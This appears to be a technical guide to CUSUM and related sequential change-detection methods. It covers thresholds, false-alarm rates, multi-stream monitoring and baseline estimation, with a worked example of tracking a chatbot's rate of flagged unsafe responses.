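*Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains Lorden's 1971 criterion as the longest average delay that can occur, whatever the data did before the change. For each possible change point, the criterion uses the earlier measurements that lead to the longest average delay. It then takes the longest of these delays across all change points.

CUSUM is slowest to detect a shift when its total is zero as the shift begins, because a positive total is already closer to the alarm threshold. Since the total starts at zero, the delay after a shift at the first measurement is also the worst-case delay, and the CUSUM column in the table above needs no correction for later shifts.

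By this standard, CUSUM is the best detector for a given ARL0. Lorden proved this to first order, and Moustakides proved it exactly. Both results assume independent measurements, a single permanent change, and known distributions before and after it. They also assume that the increment is the log-likelihood ratio, so a CUSUM with k = 0.5 is optimal only for a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data with a fixed spread.

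Lai later relaxed the assumption of independence. CUSUM remains optimal to first order if the increments use the probability of each measurement given the earlier ones, the average increment after the change settles at a positive value, and some further technical conditions hold. In principle, this covers streams like the conversations Xie wants to monitor, but it requires knowing or estimating those conditional probabilities.

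The criterion assumes that a change arrives at the worst possible moment, which is rare. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that it is the right measure when the timing of the change may depend on the data so far in an unknown way. That dependence is a strange thing to assume for a wearing machine part, but it is sensible for an attacker who can watch the same stream and wait for a quiet moment.

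In 1985, Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages over the data before the change and takes the worst case only over when the change occurs. This criterion favours variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, CUSUM's main theoretical competitor.

### How much Shiryaev–Roberts gains

The Shiryaev–Roberts total, a sum over all possible starting points, has an update as short as CUSUM's:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)

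It is exactly optimal for a different situation, where the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms, and the monitor restarts after each one. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated delays for both procedures in both situations. They used one-sided monitors of bell-curve data, each designed for the exact size of the shift. These are the average delays at an ARL0 of about 500.

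| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev–Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 433 | 488 | 362 | 247 |
| 0.1 | 166 | 209 | 141 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 25.4 | 28.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts hardly matters. Shiryaev–Roberts has a clear advantage only when the shift is a hundredth of a standard deviation and occurs long after monitoring begins, and even then its delay is half the time between false alarms. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, it detects such a late change 12 measurements sooner than CUSUM, but in the worst case it is 43 measurements slower. CUSUM is the safer default, and its running total also gives a simple estimate of when the change began.

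### The first-order delay, and its limits

Lorden's theorem leads to a short formula for the delay:

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / D

D is the mean log-likelihood ratio per measurement after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, D is δ²/2.

The logarithm comes from Lorden's proof, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out. In the proof, a new test starts at every measurement and adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum reaches a threshold. If the stream follows the baseline, a test with its threshold at ln(ARL0) has at most a 1-in-ARL0 chance of ever reaching it. CUSUM stops as soon as any of these tests reaches its threshold, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that this gives at least the desired ARL0. After the change, the sum grows by D per measurement on average, so it takes about ln(ARL0)/D measurements to reach the threshold.

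The formula is accurate only for very large ARL0. At an ARL0 of 500, it predicts a delay of 12.4 measurements for a one-sigma shift, but Moustakides and colleagues calculated 8.9. At 10,000, it predicts 18.4, and they calculated 14.8. The error stays at about 3.6 measurements, so the formula still predicts well how much the delay increases with ARL0.

The error is far larger when the evidence is weaker. For a shift of 0.1 at an ARL0 of 500, the formula gives a delay of 1,243 measurements, while the calculated delay is 166. For the chatbot, with false alarms 160,000 responses apart, the formula gives about 1,510 responses, twice CUSUM's actual delay.

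The formula ln(ARL0)/D is therefore not a strict lower bound. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses it as a floor at an ARL0 of 100, where it gives 9.2 measurements for a one-sigma shift but CUSUM needs only 5.9.

### What a wrong increment costs

The formula also assumes that the increment is the true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin works out what happens to the first-order delay when it isn't. Call the increment Y, and let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages exactly 1 in baseline data. The score's information rate is

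I = ω × (the mean of Y after the change)

and the delay becomes ln(ARL0)/I. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I equals D. Multiplying all the increments by a constant changes nothing, because ω shrinks to compensate. Any other departure from the true ratio makes I smaller than D and lengthens the delay by the factor D/I.

For bell-curve data with the increment z − k, ω is 2k and I is 2k(δ − k). A CUSUM with k = 0.5 therefore has these first-order penalties:

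| True shift, in standard deviations | D | I | Delay relative to the correct increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 times |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 times |

When the true shift is 0.5 or less, the total doesn't climb on average, so the formula doesn't apply. The monitor may still raise an alarm by chance, and does so more often than in baseline data.

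Equal ratios can correspond to very different added delays. *CUSUM and Change Detection* warns against designing for a shift of one standard deviation when the real shift is three. At an ARL0 of 370, this mistake raises the detection delay from 1.7 measurements to 2.5. The opposite mistake, designing for three when the real shift is one, more than doubles a delay of about ten measurements.

### When to use something else

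Events that require action the first time they happen need a rule that checks every response and acts on a single one. For example, a chatbot that gives one user working instructions for a weapon has failed, whatever its average rate of unsafe responses. That response adds 0.693 to the chatbot's CUSUM, the same as a mildly rude one. With an ARL0 of 160,000, the threshold is about 6.7, so it would take about ten flagged responses close together to raise an alarm. CUSUM can run alongside the single-response rule to track the rate of lesser failures.

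CUSUM is also a poor fit for brief bursts, because the usual theory assumes that the change is permanent, so a late alarm is worse than an early one but still useful. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that minimizing detection delay may be the wrong criterion for a change that ends by itself, if an alarm after the end is as bad as a miss. The detector should then be judged by its chance of detecting the change while it lasts.

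Suppose the chatbot's unsafe rate jumps to 10% for 100 responses and then returns to 2%. The burst produces ten flags on average, which raise the CUSUM total by about 5, short of the threshold. The alarm usually takes 12 or 13 flags, so CUSUM catches only about a quarter of such bursts. Counting flags in successive blocks of 100 responses, with an alarm at nine, catches 68% of bursts that fill a block. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 530,000 responses. The count does better because its blocks are as long as the burst. It loses much of that advantage when a burst straddles two blocks or is much shorter or longer than a block.

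CUSUM is poorly suited to very slow trends. If the unsafe rate rises from 2% by 0.01 percentage points a month, it will be only about 2.1% after 320 days, the average time to a false alarm. An alarm during that time is not much more likely than it would be without the trend, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Comparing a whole quarter's rate with the original baseline works better. With 45,000 responses, the standard error of the quarterly rate is about 0.07 percentage points, so the rise of 0.24 points after two years would be clear, provided the team knows the original rate accurately and has not updated the baseline since.

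Faster trends are less of a problem because CUSUM's average time to an alarm falls steadily as the rate climbs. A rise of 0.1 points a month would typically trigger an alarm within a few months. The *spc* package can calculate CUSUM's run lengths for normally distributed data with a steadily drifting mean, so a team can check how far a trend of a given slope is likely to go before the alarm.

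## Setting the reference value and the alarm threshold

The usual way to set the reference value k and the threshold h has five steps:

1. Choose δ, the smallest shift worth acting on, in baseline standard deviations.
2. Set k to δ/2.
3. Choose the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms and convert it into a number of measurements, which is the ARL0.
4. Solve for the h that gives this ARL0.
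5. Calculate the detection delay for a range of shifts, and go back to an earlier step if it is too long.

The calculations below assume an exactly known baseline and independent measurements.

### The smallest shift worth acting on

The team first decides how large a shift has to be to do enough harm to act on. If the chatbot gives a million responses a day, a rise from 2% to 4% means 20,000 more unsafe ones daily, and a rise to 2.1% means 1,000 more. A team that wouldn't change anything over the extra 1,000 should not design the CUSUM to detect them, because small shifts take more measurements to detect. With false alarms about 370 measurements apart, a CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation needs about 29 measurements to detect it, while one designed for a full standard deviation needs about 10 to detect that larger shift.

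### How often to accept a false alarm

Teams often pick a round number here, such as one false alarm a quarter. SAS also describes "economic" designs, which minimise the long-run cost of running the monitor. A rough version needs only three guesses. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, L the cost of each measurement of delay after a real change, and M the average number of measurements between real changes. False alarms then cost F/ARL0 per measurement. By the first-order formula, delays cost about L × ln(ARL0)/(D × M), where D is the information per measurement. The sum is smallest at

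ARL0 = F × M × D / L

Suppose the company samples 10,000 of the million daily responses. Each sampled response of delay then represents 100 actual responses, including two extra unsafe ones when the rate is 4%. If the company values avoiding each extra unsafe response at $1, L is $2. With $400 per false alarm and a real change every 100 days, the best ARL0 is about 1.6 million sampled responses, or 160 days. The dollar figures are guesses, but errors in them have a limited effect because doubling ARL0 lengthens the delay by only about 87 sampled responses.

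SAS describes a third method, which starts from two error probabilities, as in Wald's test. SAS warns that the actual error rates may not be close to the specified ones and recommends checking the average run lengths.

### Solving for the threshold

For normally distributed data, the statistician David Siegmund's 1985 approximation gives the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM:

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

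In this formula, δ is the actual shift, so δ = 0 gives ARL0. Δ is the average change in the total per measurement before any reset. The 1.166 corrects for the total jumping past the threshold and past zero instead of landing exactly on them. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses the approximation for its simplicity and notes that Woodall and Adams recommended it in 1993.

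Take k = 0.5 and h = 5, so that b = 6.166. In baseline data Δ is −0.5, and the formula gives

(e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 = (476.3 − 7.2) / 0.5 ≈ 938

After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10.3. SAS publishes tables calculated with a more accurate numerical method, and the formula's results agree closely with them.

| k = 0.5 | Siegmund's approximation | SAS table |
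|---|---|---|
| h = 4, baseline | 338 | 335.37 |
| h = 4, shift of 1 | 8.3 | 8.38 |
| h = 5, baseline | 938 | 930.89 |
| h = 5, shift of 1 | 10.3 | 10.38 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two measurements to the delay.

To go from a desired ARL0 to h, rearrange the baseline formula:

b = ln(1 + 2kb + 2k² × ARL0) / (2k)

Since b appears on both sides of the formula, we solve for it by starting with a guess and repeating the calculation until the answer settles. A two-sided monitor with an ARL0 of 370.4 needs an ARL0 of 740.8 for each one-sided chart. With k = 0.5 and a first guess of b = 5, the formula gives 5.931 and then 5.933, so h is 4.767. The documentation for SigmaXL, a statistical add-in for Excel, gives 4.7749 for the same design.

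Siegmund's approximation is also useful for checking published tables. For k = 0.25 and h = 6, it gives a one-sided ARL0 of 251, while SAS's table lists 350.80. That entry is almost certainly a misprint for 250.80, because the one-sided value should be twice the two-sided value, which SAS lists as 125.40.

### Why k can't be zero

With k = 0, the total has no downward drift at baseline. As Δ approaches zero, Siegmund's formula approaches b², so with h = 5 the ARL0 falls from about 938 to 6.166², or 38. For k = 0 and h = 10, the *spc* package's documentation gives an exact value of 124.66, and the approximation gives 11.166², or 124.7.

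ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold when k is positive, but only as the square of the threshold when k is zero. With k at zero, the threshold would have to be about 29 to match the k = 0.5 design's ARL0 of 931 measurements. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 30 measurements instead of 10.

A CUSUM is slow to detect a shift equal to k. For example, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, it takes 38 measurements on average to raise the alarm after a shift of 0.5.

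### Checking the delay over a range of shifts

A real shift rarely matches the size chosen in the first step exactly, so the next table compares three two-sided designs with nearly the same ARL0. The outer columns come from SAS's tables and the middle one from standard approximations.

| Actual shift | k = 0.25, h = 8 | k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | k = 1, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 368 | 370 | 358 |
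| 0.25 | 84 | 122 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 35 | 68 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A CUSUM designed for too large a shift can take dozens of extra measurements to detect a small one, while a CUSUM designed for too small a shift takes only one or two extra to detect a large one. The first step is therefore to choose the smallest shift worth acting on rather than the most likely one.

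These are worst-case delays, which assume that the total is zero when the shift begins. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation is 8.38 measurements from a total of zero, but 7.68 if the monitor has been running for a while before the shift, according to values from a 1986 paper by Crosier that the *spc* documentation reproduces.

The *spc* package can find h from k and ARL0, k from h and ARL0, or both from ARL0 and a maximum delay. Ewan and Kemp introduced the last method in 1960. With an ARL0 of 1,000 and a delay of seven measurements, their table gives k = 0.65 and h = 4.06. Since k is half the target shift, the smallest shift that a monitor can detect that quickly is about 1.3 standard deviations. A team that needs to detect smaller shifts as quickly must accept more false alarms or get more information from each measurement.

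### The chatbot at 10,000 responses a day

Suppose the company will accept one false alarm per 100 days on average. At 10,000 sampled responses a day, the ARL0 is 1,000,000 responses. The increments for detecting a rise from 2% to 4% stay the same.

Siegmund's formula is for normally distributed data, but Lorden's proof shows that a threshold of ln(ARL0) is always high enough for any CUSUM whose increments are log-likelihood ratios. Here the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Dividing it by 0.0079 nats of information per response gives a detection delay of roughly 1,740 responses, or about four hours.

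*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) proves the rule by splitting the stream into cycles, each lasting until the total falls below zero or reaches the threshold h. In baseline data, each cycle has at most an e^(−h) chance of reaching the threshold, so a false alarm takes at least e^h cycles on average. Since each cycle contains at least one measurement, a false alarm also takes at least e^h measurements on average.

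For the chatbot, this argument is far too conservative. In baseline data, 98% of cycles end at the first response because it is unflagged, so the chance that a cycle ends in a false alarm is about 60 times smaller than the upper bound in the proof. Cycles also last about three responses on average, not one. Together, these two differences make the actual ARL0 about 200 million responses, or one false alarm in 55 years.

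A threshold of about 8.5 is enough to limit false alarms to one per 100 days, and it cuts the average delay to about 980 responses, a little under two and a half hours. The rule is less conservative for normally distributed data and a shift of one standard deviation. In that case, a threshold of 5 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 148, and the actual value is 931.

The rule gives a safe starting threshold, which simulation can then help lower. Each simulated run generates responses at the 2% baseline rate until the CUSUM raises an alarm, and the average run length estimates ARL0. The standard deviation of the run lengths is about as large as their mean, so 1,000 runs estimate ARL0 to within about 3%.

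If the detection delay is still too long, sampling more responses shortens it more than lowering the threshold does. Lowering the threshold enough to produce ten times as many false alarms saves about 290 responses, or 42 minutes. Doubling the sample to 20,000 responses a day, while keeping false alarms 100 days apart, saves over an hour.

With yes-or-no data, it may be impossible to hit a target ARL0 exactly, because the CUSUM total can take only certain values. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) looked for thresholds with the smallest possible ARL0 above 500 and mostly got values between 500 and 600. For a change from 10% to 90%, no threshold gave an ARL0 between 400 and 800.

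### What ARL0 hides

An ARL0 of 100 days is an average, so false alarms won't arrive at regular 100-day intervals. In baseline data, a new cycle starts each time the CUSUM returns to zero, and every cycle has the same small chance of a false alarm. The number of cycles until a false alarm therefore follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses until the first head. The time to a false alarm is also roughly geometric, and the chance of one within x times the ARL0 is about 1 − e^(−x).

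For the chatbot, this gives a 10% chance of a false alarm within 10 days, 26% within 30 days and 63% within 100 days, and a 5% chance of no false alarm for 300 days. The median time to a false alarm is about 0.69 times the ARL0. SigmaXL's simulation of the design with an ARL0 of 370 gave a median of 255.

The geometric approximation is slightly off at the start, because the total needs time to climb from zero. For k = 0.5 and h = 3, where ARL0 is about 117, the median run length is 82 measurements and the 95th percentile is 345, based on values from Waldmann's 1986 paper. The 5th percentile is 9, compared with about 6 for a geometric distribution with the same mean.

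Run lengths vary too much to check ARL0 from a single false alarm. If the first false alarm comes after 100 days, the true ARL0 could plausibly be from 33 days to more than five years.

ARL0 is only a mean, so a detector can have a high ARL0 and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm on its first measurement half the time, and otherwise waits two million measurements, has an ARL0 of about a million. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls such false alarms "front-loaded" and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by each fixed time. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) adds a similar limit, because frequent early alarms can make a detector seem to detect changes quickly.

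*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a limit on the chance of an early false alarm for an e-detector, a detector whose false-alarm guarantee holds without full knowledge of the baseline distribution. An e-detector with an ARL0 of at least A has at most an m/A chance of a false alarm within m measurements. A CUSUM with its threshold at ln(A) meets the same limit, because e raised to the power of its total never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts total, which has an expected value of m after m baseline measurements.

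### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

Some teams care more about the chance of a false alarm during a set period than about the average time between false alarms. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes setting the threshold based on that chance for cancer registries, and *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives thresholds for streams with a fixed end.

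Suppose the chatbot's team wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a 90-day quarter. Under the geometric approximation, the ARL0 must be about 90/0.051, or 1,750 days, which is 17.5 million responses. That requires a threshold of about 11.4 and raises the average delay from 980 responses to 1,340, or from about 2.3 hours to 3.2.

A stricter design caps the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime. An ordinary CUSUM can't meet any cap below 100%, because with a constant threshold it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* points out that a lifetime cap implies an infinite ARL0. It describes CUSUMs that meet such a cap with thresholds that rise over time, so they take longer to detect changes that come later.

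Another way to meet the cap is to give every possible starting point a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and sum the weighted likelihood ratios. For a 5% cap, the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 20. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) for a change at measurement j. With these weights, if the chatbot's rate rises at the millionth response, the evidence since the change must reach ln(20) + 27.6, or 30.6, to trigger the alarm by itself. By the first-order formula, this takes about 3,860 responses, versus 1,740 with the threshold of 13.8.

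Detecting a late change takes fewer responses when the weights fall more slowly. *Non-partitioned e-detectors* uses weights proportional to 1/(j(1 + ln j)²), which reduce the number needed to about 2,870.

For this chatbot, a lifetime cap therefore delays detection by three to five hours, while for a stream of 500 responses a day the delay would be several days. The cap makes sense if an alarm triggers something drastic and hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product. If an alarm only prompts someone to look at a sample of flagged responses, an occasional false alarm does less harm than the delay.

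### Giving the total a head start

Lucas and Crosier's head start usually sets the total to h/2 when monitoring begins. If the stream follows the baseline, the total soon drifts to zero and monitoring continues as usual. The table gives their average run lengths for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Shift from the start | Total starts at 0 | Total starts at h/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 168 | 149 |
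| 0.5 | 26.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 3.34 | 2.01 |

When a stream follows the baseline, the head start shortens the average run length before a false alarm (ARL0) by only 11%, but the extra false alarms all come at the beginning. Roughly one in seven monitors on such a stream raises a false alarm before the head start wears off. Raising the alarm threshold h to about 4.1 restores the ARL0, though the extra false alarms still come early.

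A head start is much less likely to cause a false alarm when the threshold is higher. For the chatbot with h = 8.5, starting the CUSUM at 4.25 cuts the average delay from 980 responses to about 570 if the rate is already 4%. If the rate is 2%, the head start has only about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm.

A head start is most useful when there is a specific reason to suspect trouble, such as a new model version or an attempted repair after an alarm. It does not speed up detection of a shift that comes later.

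### Several CUSUMs on one stream

A team that can't settle on one target shift can run several CUSUMs on the same stream, each with its own target, and respond when any one raises an alarm. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* suggests this for registries with no single target shift of interest. False alarms from the CUSUMs add up, so three of them need an ARL0 of up to three million each to keep the combined ARL0 at one million.

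For the chatbot, the average delays in responses would be roughly as follows. Each design has a combined ARL0 of at least one million.

| Actual new rate | Designed for 3% | Designed for 4% | Designed for 8% | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 3,900 | 19,000 | 3,500 |
| 4% | 1,100 | 980 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 8% | 320 | 230 | 180 | 200 |

The combination never does badly, but it is only slightly better than the single CUSUM designed for 4% when the rate rises to 3% or 8%, and it is slightly worse when the rate rises to 4%. The figures for all three are upper estimates, because the CUSUMs share their data and their false alarms tend to coincide. Running several in parallel is more worthwhile when the plausible shifts differ by a factor of about ten.

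The thresholds can give each CUSUM a different share of the false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes assigning a weight p to each possible change, with the weights adding up to 1, and raising that change's threshold by ln(1/p). On the log-likelihood scale, a weight of one half adds 0.7 to the threshold and a weight of 1% adds 4.6.

### False alarms across many streams

Suppose the company splits its 10,000 daily responses into 50 streams by topic, with 200 responses each, to find out where a problem is. If each stream has a false alarm every 100 days on average, the team will get a false alarm about every two days.

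The simplest remedy is to make each stream's ARL0 50 times longer, so that each has a false alarm once every 5,000 days on average, or every million responses at 200 a day. This adds about ln(50), or 3.9, to each threshold and raises the average delay in detecting a rise to 4% from 2.5 days to 4.9.

Splitting the data delays detection much more than the correction does. One CUSUM on all 10,000 responses takes under two and a half hours to detect a rise that affects every topic, so the company should keep it running alongside the 50 separate ones. If a change affects several topics but not all, or reaches them at different times, the company could also add up the streams' CUSUM totals and set a single threshold for the sum. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* notes that this is simple to compute and works even when the changes are not simultaneous. The sum shows that something has changed,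 but not which topics to look at.

When many streams may change, it may be more useful to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the streams reported as changed. One false report matters less alongside 20 correct ones than on its own. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no detector with a finite ARL0 can keep this rate below 100% for every way of deciding when to report. If no stream ever changes and the team reports at the first alarm, every stream in the report is a false alarm, however long that alarm took to occur.

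One proposal is to limit the error per unit of expected monitoring time, a measure called *error over patience*. With a limit of α, the false discovery rate of a report is at most α times the expected time until that report. A team that wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% in any report within 400 measurements would set α to 0.05/400.

The procedure converts each stream's log-likelihood CUSUM total C into e^C and ranks the K streams from highest to lowest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th highest value is at least K/(αr), and reports the top r streams. With 100 streams and the α above, a single stream is reported if its value reaches 800,000, but ten streams are reported together if each reaches 80,000. The corresponding thresholds for C are 13.6 and 11.3. The guarantee doesn't require the streams to be independent, provided each stream's evidence stays valid given everything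 in the other streams.

In tests on 100 simulated streams with shifts of half a standard deviation, the version based on Shiryaev–Roberts totals detected more of the true changes, and detected them sooner, than an existing CUSUM procedure adjusted to give the same protection up to measurement 400. Bayesian methods performed better when the timing of the changes matched their assumptions.

For the company's 50 topics, a 10% limit over a 90-day quarter gives a threshold of ln(9,000,000), or 16.0, for a topic reported alone. The first-order formula then gives a delay of about 10 days. If ten topics change together, the threshold falls to 13.7 and the delay to about 8.6 days. The delay shortens only a little because the threshold falls with the logarithm of the number of topics reported, and each topic still has just 200 responses a day.

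## Establishing a baseline and coping with data that break the assumptions

The thresholds calculated so far hold for independent measurements with an exactly known baseline. Few real streams meet these conditions, and when they don't, the false-alarm rate is usually the first thing that gets worse. An easy check that catches much of the trouble is to hold back the last part of the clean data, run the finished monitor on it, and see whether the z values average about zero and the total keeps returning to zero.

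### A baseline estimated from data

The z values are calculated from an estimated mean and standard deviation. If the estimated mean is 0.1 standard deviations too low, every later z value is 0.1 too high, just as if the signal had permanently shifted by that amount. This error is too small to notice in any single measurement, but CUSUM accumulates it.

Siegmund's approximation gives the cost. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average change per measurement becomes −0.4 instead of −0.5, and ARL0 is

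(e^4.93 − 4.93 − 1) / 0.32 ≈ 415

instead of 938. An error of 0.1 is ordinary, since it is the standard error of a mean estimated from 100 measurements. The table gives the ARL0 when the estimate misses by one standard error, and about one estimate in three misses by more.

| Baseline measurements | Standard error of the mean | ARL0 if the estimate is too low | ARL0 if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
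| 50 | 0.14 | 303 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 415 | 2,260 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 646 | 1,380 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 777 | 1,140 |

An estimate that is too high makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. With 50 baseline measurements, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 10.3 to 13.4 measurements.

Errors in the estimated standard deviation also affect the ARL0. With 50 measurements, an error of 10% is typical, and an estimate 10% too small cuts the ARL0 from 938 to about 390. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a textbook example by Hawkins and Olwell in which using an estimated variance made the true ARL0 differ from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

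Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUMs designed for an ARL0 of 100, each using a mean and standard deviation estimated from 50 normally distributed measurements. Only about half of the CUSUMs reached that ARL0, and more than one in five had an ARL0 below 50.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold by an amount that they find with the bootstrap, a method that treats the baseline data as if they were the whole population. The steps are as follows:

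1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the baseline data, with replacement, and estimate the mean and standard deviation from it.
2. Calculate the threshold that someone with only this sample would choose.
3. Calculate the threshold that a monitor with these estimates would really need if the original data were the truth.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and raise the original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

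In their simulations, about 90% of the adjusted monitors reached an ARL0 of 100, and the delay grew only slightly. They also tried choosing the threshold so that ARL0 was right on average across all possible baseline samples, but this made matters worse. With 50 measurements, the two errors in the table give ARL0s of 303 and 3,300, whose average is well above 938. Correcting the average therefore lowers the threshold, which leaves the unlucky teams with even more false alarms.

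The other remedy is a longer baseline. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say many hundreds of readings are required. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements (five per group in its simulations) when the run length to a false alarm needs a firm guarantee.

The chatbot with 10,000 sampled responses a day needs more data than these figures suggest, because each safe-or-unsafe mark carries little information. With two days of baseline data, the flagged rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the team sets the baseline at 2.0% and the true rate is 2.1%, false alarms come roughly every 43 days instead of every 100. Two weeks of data cut the standard error to 0.04 points, and underestimating the rate by that much leads to false alarms about every 70 days.

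When there is no time to collect a long baseline, a *self-starting* CUSUM can begin after a few measurements. It standardizes each new measurement using the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones. It then converts the result to a standard normal value through Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample. If the data are normal, these values are independent and the usual thresholds give exactly the intended ARL0.

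Researchers disagree about whether that solves the problem. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that two teams with different first measurements will still have different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the differences average out if each team collects new starting data after every alarm. They do over many alarms, but a team that gets one alarm a year will use the same starting data for a long time. The adjusted threshold better suits that team and anyone who runs several monitors from the same estimates.

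Self-starting monitors also have to catch a shift quickly, because the shifted measurements soon enter the running mean. If a shift of one standard deviation comes after 20 baseline measurements, then 20 measurements later half the measurements in the mean are shifted, the apparent shift has shrunk to 0.5 standard deviations, and the total stops climbing. By then it has gained only about 3.9 on average, short of a threshold of 5. If the same shift comes after 100 baseline measurements, the total gains about 19 on average before it stops climbing.

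### Measurements that depend on one another

If a logging fault records every measurement twice, CUSUM adds every increment twice, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ARL0 falls from 938 log entries to about 138, although each entry looks normal on its own.

Milder dependence has the same effect if high measurements tend to follow high ones, because chance deviations last longer and the total climbs further before it falls back. If high measurements tend to follow low ones, deviations cancel faster than expected, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms than planned but takes longer than necessary to detect shifts.

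Analysts can look for dependence by calculating the correlation between each baseline measurement and the next. In 500 independent measurements, it will usually lie within 0.09 of zero. Sometimes the dependence comes from the sampling and is easy to remove. If the chatbot's sample took two responses from each conversation and both always got the same mark, the threshold of 8.5 would give a false alarm about every three days instead of every 100 days. Sampling one response per conversation fixes this problem.

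When the dependence is in the process itself, one of the two main repairs is to monitor *forecast residuals*. The team fits a model that predicts each measurement from the earlier ones, then runs CUSUM on the prediction errors. In the simplest case, each measurement keeps half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, so the residual is the current deviation minus half of the previous one. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the standard thresholds apply.

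However, the forecast partly adapts to a lasting shift. After a shift of one standard deviation, the first residual shifts by the full amount, but later ones shift by only half, because the forecast already includes the other half. This smaller shift equals 0.58 residual standard deviations. The reference value should therefore be about 0.29, and the first-order delay is three times as long as for independent measurements. No scoring method can recover this loss, because correlated measurements contain some of the same information.

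The other repair keeps the original measurements and finds a threshold that allows for their dependence. Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*, did this for sunspot counts from observatories around the world, using a *block bootstrap*:

1. Draw blocks of, say, 50 consecutive measurements at random from the baseline data, and join them into a long artificial series. Within each block the dependence stays intact.
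2. Run CUSUM on the series with a trial threshold and record when it raises an alarm.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and average the results to estimate ARL0.
4. Raise the threshold if the estimate is below the target and lower it if it is above, until the two agree.

For an ARL0 of 200 with k = 0.75, this gave a threshold of 8.5. Siegmund's approximation gives about 2.9 for independent normal data. Sunspot counts are skewed as well as correlated, so correlation explains only part of the difference. A threshold taken from a standard table would have caused frequent false alarms.

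Mathieu and colleagues also compared the two repairs on artificial data. They generated series with a complicated dependence, including a slight trend, and fitted a common forecasting model that was too simple for them, so the residuals were still correlated. The residual monitor's ARL0 was well below its target for positively correlated series and well above it for negatively correlated ones. The block bootstrap came closer to the target in both cases. When the data did follow a simple forecasting model, the residual monitor did slightly better. It makes sense, then, to try residuals first, check that they are uncorrelated, and use the block bootstrap if they aren't. However, the block bootstrap can't reproduce dependence that lasts longer than a block.

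### A baseline that moves

A baseline can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's prompts are ordinary, with 1% of responses flagged, and 10% are about computer security, with 11% flagged. Overall, 2% of responses are flagged. If security prompts grow to 20% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 3%, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after about 3,900 responses, although the chatbot treats every prompt as it did before. Alarms caused by such changes usually follow the calendar or reported changes in traffic, for example by coming every Monday.

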